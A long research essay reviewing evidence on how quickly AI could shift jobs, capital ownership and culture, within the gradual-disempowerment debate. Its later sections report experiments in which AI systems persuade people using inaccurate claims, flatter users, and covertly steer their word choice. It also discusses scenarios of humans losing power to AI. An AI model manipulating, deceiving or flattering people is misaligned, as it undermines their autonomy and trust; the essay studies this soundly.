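More recent data from Norway still show little effect. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Kostøl, 2026) counted all private-sector jobs up to February 2026 and found that employment had grown since October 2022 by 0.1 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.3 per cent in the least exposed. A second Norwegian study, by Dennis Facius and Roberto Iacono, used data going back to 2015, which makes it easier to tell a new trend from an old one. It found slight effects on people early in their careers, too small to be statistically significant, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026). Iacono saw a tendency that could make it harder for young people to enter exposed occupations, but said it was "simply too early to tell".

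### Adoption and labour's share of income

AI use has spread much faster than any effect on jobs. Surveys that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite show that the share of American workers using AI is approaching 50 per cent. In the Danish occupations, about 40 per cent of workers had used chatbots at work even where their employer didn't encourage it or provide tools or training, and about 7 per cent used them daily. A 2026 study of firms by Yotzov and colleagues, which Humlum and Vestergaard cite, found widespread adoption but little perceived effect on employment. Adoption figures are certainly about AI, but they don't measure how far dependence on humans has fallen.

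Labour's share of income is a broader measure, and changes in it are harder to attribute to AI. Kulveit and colleagues say it has been around 60 per cent in the United States for over a century, and they describe a scenario in which it falls towards zero.

Labour's share of income can also fall without AI doing anybody's job. Many economists think it has drifted down since about 2000, well before language models. If profits grow faster than pay, for instance because firms sell many chips and data centres, workers get a smaller share of a larger total income even if nobody is dismissed.

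### Reasons to expect slow or fast change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but firms have to turn these into dependable products, and other firms have to reorganise their work around the products. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the electrification of factories, where owners gained little from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned buildings, production lines and jobs. Regulation and caution slow adoption further in fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and checking AI, so the economy would still depend on people even after extensive automation.

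The Danish results fit this account well. Workers took up chatbots within two years, rearranged some of their tasks, and earned what they would have earned anyway. But these results also fit a delayed surge, so they are weak evidence about earnings ten years after adoption. Humlum and Vestergaard compare them with the early years of computers, when firms spent heavily on training and reorganisation and the benefits came only later.

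Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why AI could spread faster than electricity did. The first is competition. Regulation adds to the pressure, because employers must provide people, but not AI systems, with a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions. Competition has not yet pushed Danish firms into replacing people, since employment at firms that encouraged chatbots changed much as it did at other firms. That may change once AI can run a whole process instead of only speeding up the person in charge of it.

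AI workers can also be copied. A new surgeon or engineer takes years to train, while a firm that has one AI system able to do the job can have a thousand for the price of the computing power. This weakens the usual economic reassurance that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour of typing is an hour not spent on law. Jan Kulveit, the first author of the thesis paper, points out in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026) that an AI system doesn't have to choose between the two tasks if it can start another copy of itself. Hiring a person could then make sense only at a wage thousands of times lower than today's minimum wage.

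Copying an AI system speeds up the step that took longest with human experts, but it does much less to shorten the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. For example, a hospital with a thousand copies of a good diagnostic system still has to decide who is liable for the system's errors.

A third reason is that people may stop training for jobs that they expect to disappear. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment, and it can start before the technology works. Students avoid the profession, firms cut their trainee programmes, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more attractive. The fall in American entry-level hiring is the first sign one would expect, but it could just as well come from caution about the economy, since hiring has slowed in general. If the fall continues, its effects will be much larger later. A firm that takes on no junior accountants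 in 2026 will have few experienced ones to promote in 2036, and may then need AI to do their work.

Of the three, anticipatory disinvestment matters most for the point of no return, because replacing a missing generation of specialists takes as long as training a new one. Employers can, by contrast, rehire people they dismissed last year.

### Do people need wages if they own the machines?

Davidson, like Wiblin, objects that losing income from work would not end human economic power, because people would still own the capital. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to the human owners of machines, land and companies. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from cheap copies would push their pay down to little more than their running costs, so they couldn't save. Governments could tax whatever was left. People wouldn't need to understand the new economy, since AI could invest for them, as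 fund managers do now.

Korinek and Suh's model supports part of this. It has a single representative household, which supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When wages collapse in the baseline scenario, the household gets richer because its capital grows by 18 per cent a year. The curve that Kulveit and colleagues borrowed from the model therefore shows wages collapsing in an economy where nobody becomes poor.

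Real households differ, however, and Davidson concedes that only a small fraction of people would own most of the capital. He expects economic power to become concentrated among those people but to remain with humans. A family that lives on its wages and has little in savings would start to lose economic influence when it lost those wages, whatever happened to humanity's overall share.

Kulveit replies, much as Duvenaud did to Wiblin, that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, he notes that economists usually take secure property rights as given, although a property right is often just a row in a database run by a government or a company. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that capital, including factories and data centres, will become more important than labour, and that society will have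 less incentive to care about people as a result. So capital could keep its value without protecting those who own only a little of it.

Davidson asked what would be new about this, since property already depends entirely on the state. One answer in the discussion of his notes was that wages are a fallback. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses his pension may go hungry. People without wages would live as Britain's landowners once did, on rents that last only as long as the law protects them. The danger would grow even if the state became no less trustworthy, because people would have nothing to live on if it failed them and could no longer put pressure on it by refusing to work.

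Kulveit also doubts that legal ownership will mean control. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and its predecessors collected money that kings could spend. The king now has almost no say in what it collects or where the money goes. Owners of AI companies might similarly have income in their name but not make the decisions. The comparison is loose, because kings lost that power to other people, often after violent conflict. Davidson expects owners with honest AI advisers to notice what is happening and object. If he is right, Kulveit's argument works only if AI doesn't fully serve its owners or the owners fail to act together.

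The dispute affects how to measure the speed of economic change. Wages could collapse within the 5 or 20 years that Korinek and Suh assumed, while people kept their claim on the profits for as long as governments enforced it. To make that claim last, Davidson suggests that the state use taxes on AI to give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then not need the state to decide every year whether to support them. The state would still have to protect their investments and set up the scheme while voters could still insist on it.

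## Culture across generations: how attitudes to same-sex marriage changed

Voters would insist on such a scheme only if they still believed that people should share in the proceeds of AI. There is good reason to expect such beliefs to last, because most adults seem to keep the views they formed when young. A society's average view therefore changes mainly as older people die and younger people with other views replace them. If views about AI follow this pattern, culture would take generations to stop favouring people, however fast jobs disappeared.

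### Separating cohort replacement from individual change

Sociologists call this process cohort replacement, a cohort being the people born in a certain period. The alternative is individual change, in which living people change their minds.

In a hypothetical town, 30 per cent of adults accept some practice, including 10 per cent of the oldest third and 40 per cent of the rest. Over the next 20 years, the oldest third die and an equal number of young adults, 70 per cent of whom accept the practice, take their place. Meanwhile, acceptance among the survivors rises from 40 to 55 per cent. Overall acceptance is now 60 per cent. If the survivors had kept their old views, it would be 50 per cent, so cohort replacement accounts for 20 points of the 30-point rise and individual change for the other 10.

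Most surveys question different people each time, so researchers have to work out the two effects from how each cohort's average moves. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, did this by fitting a straight line to acceptance, with one slope for the year of the survey, $b_t$, and another for the year of birth, $b_c$. Then

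$$\text{individual change} = b_t\,(t_{\text{last}}-t_{\text{first}}), \qquad \text{cohort replacement} = b_c\,(\bar c_{\text{last}}-\bar c_{\text{first}})$$

where $t$ is the survey year and $\bar c$ is the average birth year of the adults in that survey. The method can't isolate the effects of growing older, because anyone's age is just the survey year minus the birth year.

There is a limit to how fast cohort replacement can change average opinion. An adult life lasts about 60 years, so roughly one adult in 60 dies each year and a new adult takes their place. If acceptance is 60 percentage points higher among the young than the old, as in the imaginary town, the average rises by one point a year. Even if everyone who died had rejected the practice and everyone who turned 18 accepted it, the average would rise by only about 1.7 points a year.

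### How settled adults' views are

A panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly, gives a more direct test. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) uses three panels from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Interviewers questioned each panel three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. The 183 questions covered attitudes, such as views on abortion and race, and behaviour, such as going to church or owning a gun.

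Someone who gives a new answer at the second interview may have changed their mind for good, or may simply have misread the question. The third interview helps to tell which. If the change was real, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. If people only fluctuate around a settled view, the first two answers should predict the third equally well. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated

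$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \beta\,[\varphi\,y_2 + (1-\varphi)\,y_1]$$

where $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are a person's three answers, $\alpha$ is a constant and $\beta$ measures how consistent the answers are. A $\varphi$ of 0.5 means settled views, and a value near 1 means lasting change.

Most estimates of $\varphi$ were between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 of the 183 items showed no sign of lasting change. On one item, 2,259 people said three times whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Between the first and second interviews, 257 of them switched. If all the switches had been noise, about 129 of the 257 would have repeated their new answer at the third interview, and 147 did. So only about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good. The rate of lasting change was similarly low on most items and never above 5 per cent. On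 a few questions, including whether people see themselves as liberal or conservative, lasting change disappeared after the age of 30.

These results support the slow view of culture. But the test compares people's positions relative to one another, so it would miss a shift in which everyone moved the same distance in the same direction. Four years is also a short time. If 1 per cent of people changed their minds every two years, always in the same direction, that would add up to 10 per cent in 20 years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which uses six longer panels, points to growing evidence that people's attitudes change after major life transitions.

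Kiley and Vaisey also found a clear exception in attitudes to gay rights, where all six questions showed lasting change among adults. Support for legalising marijuana had risen steeply too, but they attribute its recent rise mainly to cohort replacement rather than to adults changing their minds.

### The fastest change on record

The share of Americans who agreed that same-sex couples should have the right to marry rose from 11.6 per cent in 1988 to 59.2 per cent in 2016. *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld 2017) compared 483 attitudes in the General Social Survey and found that none had changed more than this one. Support for same-sex marriage rose by 1.76 percentage points a year, while the median attitude moved by 0.24. Gallup's *U.S. Same-Sex Marriage Support Holds at 71% High* reports a similar rise on a differently worded question, from about a quarter in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2023.

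A rise of 1.76 points a year is slightly faster than cohort replacement could produce even if everyone who died was opposed and every new adult was in favour. Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, also judge the change too rapid for cohort replacement to be the only cause. The sociologist Dawn Baunach decomposed the trend between 1988 and 2006. Rosenfeld cites her as attributing less than half of it to cohort replacement, and other researchers citing her put the share at about a third. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020), using data on 13,483 adults up to 2018, also found that the rise came mainly from a change across all ages.

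Kranjac and Wagmiller's results show how the balance shifted over time. They studied a related measure with a longer history, the share of Americans who consider sex between two adults of the same sex "not wrong at all". It rose from 11.8 per cent in 1973 to 58.3 per cent in 2018. The table gives their estimates in percentage points and the yearly rates calculated from them.

| Period | Individual change | Per year | Cohort replacement | Per year |
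|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | −0.3 | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +0.9 | +4.9 | +0.4 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +1.3 | +8.2 | +0.5 |

Cohort replacement, in which younger generations take the place of older ones, raised acceptance in all three periods, but never by more than about half a point a year. At first, individuals became less tolerant over time, which cancelled out this effect. Later they became more accepting, and this raised acceptance faster than cohort replacement did. Opinion barely moved for 18 years, and the rapid change that followed came from people who were mostly already adults. Stable poll results are therefore poor evidence that opinion will remain stable.

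In one panel study, however, the sociologists Michael Emerson and Laura Essenberg of Rice University re-interviewed Americans first surveyed in 2006 and found that their views on same-sex marriage had hardened but not changed overall, according to Pacific Standard's *Gay Marriage*. This is hard to reconcile with the table, which shows acceptance among living people rising by more than a point a year in this period. The General Social Survey's own panels, which overlap with theirs, also found that adults changed their answers on gay rights and kept to the new ones. The evidence for individual change is stronger, though the exact share of the overall shift it accounts for depends on the method.

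### What made it fast

Rosenfeld dates the turning point to about 1992. In 1991, 77.4 per cent of Americans said that gay sex was always wrong, and two years later 66.1 per cent did. Attitudes began to soften at about the same time among people in their twenties, forties and sixties, which suggests that events changed their minds. He points to Bill Clinton's presidential campaign, in which a major party's nominee spoke up for gay people for the first time. Political leaders have the most influence on subjects that people know little about first-hand, and most Americans then didn't know anyone openly gay. Rosenfeld acknowledges that the timing doesn't prove Clinton caused the change.

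His other explanation is personal contact. The share of Americans who said they had a gay or lesbian friend or acquaintance rose from 22.6 per cent in 1985 to 67 per cent in 2008, as more gay people came out. In Rosenfeld's statistical model, having such a friend raises the chance that someone supports same-sex marriage from, for example, 35 to 53 per cent, after allowing for age, party and region. Gay people may have come out first to friends who already supported them, so the true effect could be smaller. But in a 2013 Pew Research Center poll, described by the sociology website The Society Pages, about a third of those who had changed their minds said it was because they knew someone gay.

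Contact with gay people changed attitudes slowly, however. Most Americans had a gay friend or acquaintance by about 1995, but most did not support same-sex marriage until about 2012.

Money doesn't explain the speed of the change, since in the early 1990s the main national groups opposed to gay rights took in more than ten times as much as the main groups in favour. A widespread belief that the outcome was inevitable may have helped. The Survey Center on American Life's *The Diverging Trajectories of Same-Sex Marriage & Abortion* (2021) lists this belief among the causes of same-sex marriage's rise. Support for legal abortion, by comparison, rose only from 57 to 60 per cent in the same 25 years.

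### Would views on AI change as fast?

Some of these conditions would carry over to questions such as whether AI should decide benefit claims or have legal rights. Contact with AI has spread much faster than contact with openly gay friends did, since about half of American workers came to use AI within a few years. But this contact may persuade people less. Rosenfeld argues that meeting gay people was unusually effective because heterosexuals usually got to know them before learning they were gay. Chatbot users generally know from the start that they are talking to a machine. Still, the protests over GPT-4o showed that some users can become deeply attached to a chatbot within months.

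Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from automation to spend heavily on influencing public opinion. That spending might not succeed, since supporters of same-sex marriage won with far less money than their opponents. But those supporters had a simple claim to equal treatment, and they could introduce doubtful legislators to married couples in their own districts. People who want to keep a human in charge of benefit claims might find that kind of appeal easier to make than a software company would.

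Views on AI could also change faster than views on marriage, because AI itself keeps changing. Kiley and Vaisey found the most lasting change in people's confidence in the executive branch of government. That change was concentrated in the panel that spanned a change of president, when the same question came to refer to different people. Similarly, Rosenfeld reports that the share of Americans who thought their country should have stayed out of the Vietnam War rose from 22.5 per cent in 1964 to 56.9 per cent in 1972, or 4.3 points a year, as the war went badly. Someone who refused in 2023 to let an AI system handle their taxes might agree in 2026 because the system has become more reliable, without any change in their values, and an accident could turn them against it just as quickly.

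People can take up a practice before they approve of it. Kiley and Vaisey found that changes in behaviour, such as joining a church or switching party, lasted better than changes in private opinion, because other people and institutions help keep them in place. A manager who lets AI choose whom to interview may still believe that people should make such decisions, but that belief has little effect once the company has closed its recruitment office. Delegation to AI could therefore spread well before polls show much support for it, while legal rights for AI would probably need more open agreement.

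Researchers would need to survey the same people at least three times over several years to find out which pattern people's views on AI follow. They would also need to describe the AI the same way each time, or they couldn't tell whether people's values had changed or the product had.

Individual change can also reverse. A Gallup poll reported by Fortune (2026) found that support for same-sex marriage had fallen from 71 to 65 per cent by May 2026. Among Republicans it had fallen to 37 per cent, from 49 per cent three years earlier. The poll covered 1,001 adults with a margin of error of 4 points, according to Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026), so the overall fall is only slightly larger than chance could produce. The Republican fall is steeper, at 4 points a year, but it may partly reflect changes in who calls themselves a Republican, since Kiley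 and Vaisey found that people make lasting changes of party more readily than they change most of their opinions.

### Cultural drift and selection between societies

The speed of a cultural change doesn't show whether it is good for the people who adopt it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, worries about cultural drift, in which beliefs and practices change with nothing to keep them beneficial to the people who adopt them. He compares cultures to species, which stay adapted only while selection removes harmful variants faster than new ones appear.

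When practices vary within a society, selection can be quick. A farmer whose crop fails can copy a neighbour whose crop didn't. But when everyone shares a norm, there is no alternative nearby to copy. On Hanson's account, selection then removes a harmful norm only when the whole society declines and societies with other norms replace it. This happened often when the world had thousands of small peasant cultures, many of them close to famine or at war. Today's few large cultures resemble one another and are rich and mostly peaceful, so they can live with harmful norms for a long time. They also change their values faster than peasant cultures did.

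Hanson's main example is the fall in birth rates below the level that keeps a population stable. He thinks the correction may come from insular groups with many children, such as the Amish. A group of 400,000 people that doubled every 20 years would take ten doublings, or 200 years, to reach about 400 million, while the norm of having few children that it displaced might have spread in a few decades.

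Hanson's theory is difficult to test, because whole societies seldom fail and they usually have several problems when they do. Its standard for a norm is whether the people who hold it survive and multiply, but many people would rather have fewer children and more freedom. Societies can also change a shared norm without collapsing first, as Americans did with same-sex marriage in about 25 years, through argument and personal experience. This kind of correction is much faster than the kind Hanson describes, but it requires people to notice a problem and care about it.

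*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes another quick correction. Davidson expects people whom AI exploits to do visibly badly and lose status, while those who use it well flourish and are imitated, including by later generations. This could work for an addictive companion app, since friends and relatives can see what happens to a heavy user. It would work less well if every ministry left public decisions to machines, because no citizen would look worse off than another, and the damage might appear only after the officials who could have taken the decisions back had retired.

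Culture could drift into harms of that kind over years and take generations to correct them. With AI, the correction might never come. Kulveit and colleagues point out that societies which failed to meet basic human needs have eventually collapsed, because they depended on people. A society that depended on machines could survive without meeting those needs, so its norms could last even if they were bad for people. Habits that spread directly between AI agents would not even need people to adopt them.

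### If the older generation doesn't die

Davidson gives a reason to think the most extreme drift won't happen. Culture often changes radically because the older generation dies, and he doesn't expect that here. He also expects people to know they have long, very comfortable lives to lose, which should make them less willing to gamble on AI that might kill them.

Kiley and Vaisey's results support Davidson on most subjects, but the marriage case doesn't. Kranjac and Wagmiller estimate that individual change accounted for more than two thirds of the combined effect between 2002 and 2018, so the trend would have continued, though more slowly, even if no older Americans had died. Davidson's remark also matters less if the process needs only a tolerant minority, as Critch believes. At present rates, people who turned 18 in the past six years make up about 10 per cent of adults, although few of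 them run a company or a ministry.

Longer lives would proportionally slow cohort replacement. If adult life lasted 120 years instead of 60, the fastest that replacement could shift public opinion would fall from about 1.7 percentage points a year to about 0.8. If a generation that had grown up with AI trusted it too much, older people's views would keep their influence for longer. But mistaken views would also last longer, since someone who decided at 30 that AI deserved to replace humanity could keep voting for that for another century.

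## Culture within months: speech, writing and music after ChatGPT

Americans changed their minds about same-sex marriage at a speed set by people, who had to come out, meet one another and argue. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to lift that limit. Ideas, customs and songs have so far spread only as fast as people could invent them, try them out and pass them on. A newspaper can test two headlines on its readers and keep the one that gets more clicks. An AI system could write and test thousands, and do the same with slogans or arguments. Kulveit and colleagues expect four effects:

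- AI could find and exploit people's psychological weaknesses more efficiently than recommendation algorithms already do.
- Ideologies could become more extreme, because conspiracy theories, partisan stories and absolute moral codes would go through many more rounds of refinement.
- Customs that took centuries to develop, and that keep competing interests in balance, could quickly give way to alternatives that are more appealing at first but destructive later.
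- People would have less time to develop "antibodies", such as the wariness they slowly acquired towards spam and online propaganda.

AI doesn't need tastes or aims of its own for this to happen. Even if people remained the only audience and their clicks decided what survived, the process could produce culture that harms them. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how large the acceleration would be, but researchers can measure it from the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

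### ChatGPT's favourite words in spoken English

Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, above all "delve". *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examined whether people had started to say these words aloud. Unscripted speech is better evidence of adoption than essays are, because speakers have to think of the words themselves and can't paste them in. The latest version of the study covers 824,634 podcast episodes of spontaneous talk in English, published between 2017 and April 2026.

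Word use changes over time anyway, so comparing a word's frequency before and after ChatGPT's release would be misleading. The researchers therefore compared each word with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT does not favour and that had followed the same trend before the release. The estimated effect is any gap that opens between the word and its control after the release.

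Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was 44 per cent more common in science and technology podcasts than its control. The difference was about 30 per cent in education and business podcasts and 9 per cent in a general sample. In sports podcasts, the word became slightly rarer. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts. When the researchers repeated the analysis with earlier, made-up release dates, they found no such increase.

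Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and later fell to 15 per cent below its control in science and technology podcasts and 35 per cent below in the general sample. By then, press and social media had made the word notorious as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention and stayed more common than before ChatGPT.

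The decline of "delve" looks like one of the antibodies that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it formed in less than two years. But people can only avoid an influence they have noticed. In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that secretly stuck to one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change how people speak, but it only measured the effect over a few minutes.

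*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), a separate study of unscripted speech, also found that people had moderately increased their use of some words typical of AI. It warns that chatbots may only have amplified words that were already becoming popular. It also notes that the rise in speech was weaker than the sharp rise in writing, probably because much of the writing came straight from chatbots.

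A change in vocabulary is weak evidence of a change in values. Someone who starts to say "meticulous" instead of "careful" can hold the same opinions as before. Opinions may also be harder to change than word choice, since people seldom have a reason to defend one synonym over another.

### AI-assisted writing

Written text changed faster and much more. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much of the text in several large collections AI had written or substantially revised, including 687,241 complaints to the American consumer finance regulator, 537,413 corporate press releases and 15,919 press releases from United Nations country teams.

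| Type of text | Starting level | In 2023 | In 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints | 1.5% (false positives) | 15.3% in August | 17.7% in August |
| Press releases on Newswire | 2–3% (false positives) | 24.3% in December | 23.8% in September |
| UN press releases | 3.1% in early 2023 | 10.1% in the third quarter | 13.7% in the third quarter |

Most of the increase came within a year of ChatGPT's release, after which growth slowed or stopped. Everyone who wanted the tool may have had it by then, or text from newer models may have been harder to detect. In small firms' job advertisements, AI wrote 10 to 15 per cent of the text for some kinds of job if the firm was founded after 2015, but usually less than 5 per cent if it was founded before 1980. So even a change this quick partly involves cohort replacement, though the cohorts are of firms rather than people.

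More recent data show no plateau across the web as a whole. Visokay, Pan and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages from 2019 to August 2026 in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). They estimated how often AI detectors raise false alarms using pages from before 2022, nearly all written by people, and corrected for it. By August 2026, about 24 per cent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

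This acceleration doesn't necessarily mean that writers are adopting AI faster, because Visokay and colleagues counted all the pages online at a given time, old and new. They cite a count by the firm Graphite, which found that AI's share of newly published English-language articles rose sharply, then stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. Even if AI produced a constant half of new pages each year, its share of the whole web would rise for years as new pages replaced old ones.

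AI text is also spread unevenly. It appeared on 27.5 per cent of pages on the sites with the fewest important links to them, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, but on only 11.6 per cent of pages on the most central sites. It was also less common on government and university sites than on commercial ones. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found that 9.1 per cent of 186,000 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 were partly or wholly AI-generated, and that few newspapers told their readers.

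These figures measure how much people rely on AI, not how much culture still depends on humans. A dog-walker who asks a chatbot to tidy up her home page still decides what it should say. But the figures do show one way culture can change without the people in it changing. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* compared AI systems to immigrants. A country's culture can change quickly when many newcomers arrive, even if nobody already living there dies or changes their mind. Similarly, the average web page can change within months even if every human writer goes on writing as before. The culture around people also changes as they spend more of the day reading or talking to AI, whether or not they come to resemble it.

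### Music that few people play

Deezer, a French music streaming service, publishes figures on how much AI music it receives and how much of it people play. In early 2025 it received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. By April 2026 the figure was 75,000, or 44 per cent of all new tracks (The Star, *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer*, 2026). In July, AI tracks passed half of daily uploads for the first time (Belfiore, *Deezer*, 2026). By October, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day.

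People still listen to little AI music. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a company announcement, reports that AI music makes up between 1 and 3 per cent of streams on Deezer, the same range as in April. Even that overstates its audience, because up to 85 per cent of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, usually generated by bots to collect royalties. If 85 per cent were still fraudulent, people listening to AI music would account for only 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams.

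The gap between AI music's share of uploads and its share of streams on Deezer is weaker evidence of low demand than it appears. Uploads are all new tracks, while streams include decades of older recordings, so most new human music would also have a small share of streams. The low figure also partly reflects Deezer's policy of keeping the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so listeners rarely come across them by chance. The Star reports that AI-generated bands have collected millions of streams on Spotify without listeners being told how the music was made.

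A later Deezer announcement suggests that people don't always know when they are choosing AI-generated music. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) describes a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, in which 74 per cent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57 per cent brought at least one fully AI-generated track with them. The two groups were different, and one track in a large collection is hardly a change of taste. Still, in a blind test in the previous year's survey, 97 per cent of people could not tell two AI songs from a human one.

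AI music could also affect culture without winning an audience, by taking income from musicians. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify, Apple Music and several other services divide royalties in proportion to streams, so undetected bots take money from everyone else. A study for CISAC, which represents authors' societies and so has an interest in the matter, forecast that nearly 25 per cent of creators' revenues would be at risk by 2028. If musicians gave up for lack of money, listeners would have less human music, even if they had never wanted AI music.

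### Who decides what people want?

Deezer's figures seem to support Davidson's view that the people with the money will decide what culture gets made. He argues that even an ideology in favour of human extinction would struggle to find buyers, because people have strong instincts against dying. Some 45 per cent of streaming users in the 2025 survey said they would like to filter out AI music and, much as Davidson would predict, Deezer has promised a switch that does so before the end of 2026.

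In a reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit argues that culture is to some extent "what the consumers are made of", and so rejects economists' usual practice of taking what consumers want as given. Modern Westerners, to use the thesis paper's historical example, regard individual freedom as central to a good life, an idea that would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. They learned to value free choice from a culture they did not choose, even though they choose freely among the books and films on offer.

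The commenter who doubted that AI could win people over by sheer volume contrasted this with the court of Louis XVI. The aristocrats there had the money, but they read Voltaire, who was hostile to their privileges, because he was far wittier than anyone who defended them. Some were sincerely persuaded to give up some of their power. AI would make wit like this no longer scarce.

Davidson answered that people would own the AI producing the culture. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf objected that people already produce clickbait for profit. Human ownership therefore doesn't guarantee that culture will serve its audience, though it may well serve the owners.

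Davidson later conceded that ordinary competition would shift culture in favour of handing decisions to AI, even if people kept their economic power. He still doubted that this would disempower everyone, as long as AI did not seek power.

Evidence that contact with AI changes what people want, including people who did not ask for that contact, would help settle the dispute. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides some. Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a person or a chatbot. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Participants rated the chatbot's support above a human's only if they had chosen the chatbot. But talking to it made people more willing to choose AI next time, whichever they had originally wanted.

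In a second part of the research, done with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI system for five minutes a day over 28 days. Those who had personal conversations came to prefer AI more, and people less, for discussing personal matters. Conversations on other subjects did not have this effect.

This is a small-scale example of the process Kulveit describes, since supply created some of its own demand within a month. It also bears on the concern in the thesis paper about old customs, because turning to friends in trouble is one of them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) provides similar evidence from 1,400 American adults followed for three weeks. Some of them had 12 conversations about personal problems with an AI system that flattered them, and they came to find dealing with other people more work and less rewarding. But people who say they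 prefer a chatbot have not necessarily lost touch with their friends, and three or four weeks are too short to show whether the change would outlast the novelty.

### How long persuasion lasts

The best evidence on duration comes from political persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the policies they expected to argue for best, and had three weeks' notice and paid time to prepare.

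AI was more persuasive than every group it was compared with. Its advantage seems to have come from how much it could say and how quickly. It made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. This fits the prediction that AI would exploit human weaknesses more efficiently.

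The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies a second time, usually about ten months after the conversation, most of the effect had disappeared.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not distinguishable from zero) |

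In a separate experiment, people gave much more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children when AI tried to persuade them than when professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Most people thus drifted back towards their earlier views, as one would expect if adults' attitudes are largely settled. But the remaining 1.9 points came from a single conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, while even support for same-sex marriage rose by only 1.76 points a year. The first figure measures how strongly people agree and the second how many agree, but the comparison shows that a small lasting effect could matter if it reached a whole population and always moved people in the same direction.

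Neither condition is easy to meet. The participants were paid for their attention, and few voters would spend a quarter of an hour arguing about policy with a campaign's chatbot. Rival campaigns would also use AI, and their effects might largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues see more danger in the companies that supply the models, because these companies could tilt many debates at once by deciding which positions their AI will argue for. Repetition might add to the effect, but the experiment measured only single conversations on each policy. People may also be slow to develop resistance, since earlier research found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

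A view on a policy is also less fundamental than a moral value. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, a small experiment from 2026, found that people's moral judgements were still different about two weeks after they had talked to a chatbot. Only 47 people, with an average age of 22 to 23, took part in the follow-up. Two weeks is also a short time for judging whether a change in values lasts, given that AI's effect on policy views had shrunk by about 85 per cent within ten months.

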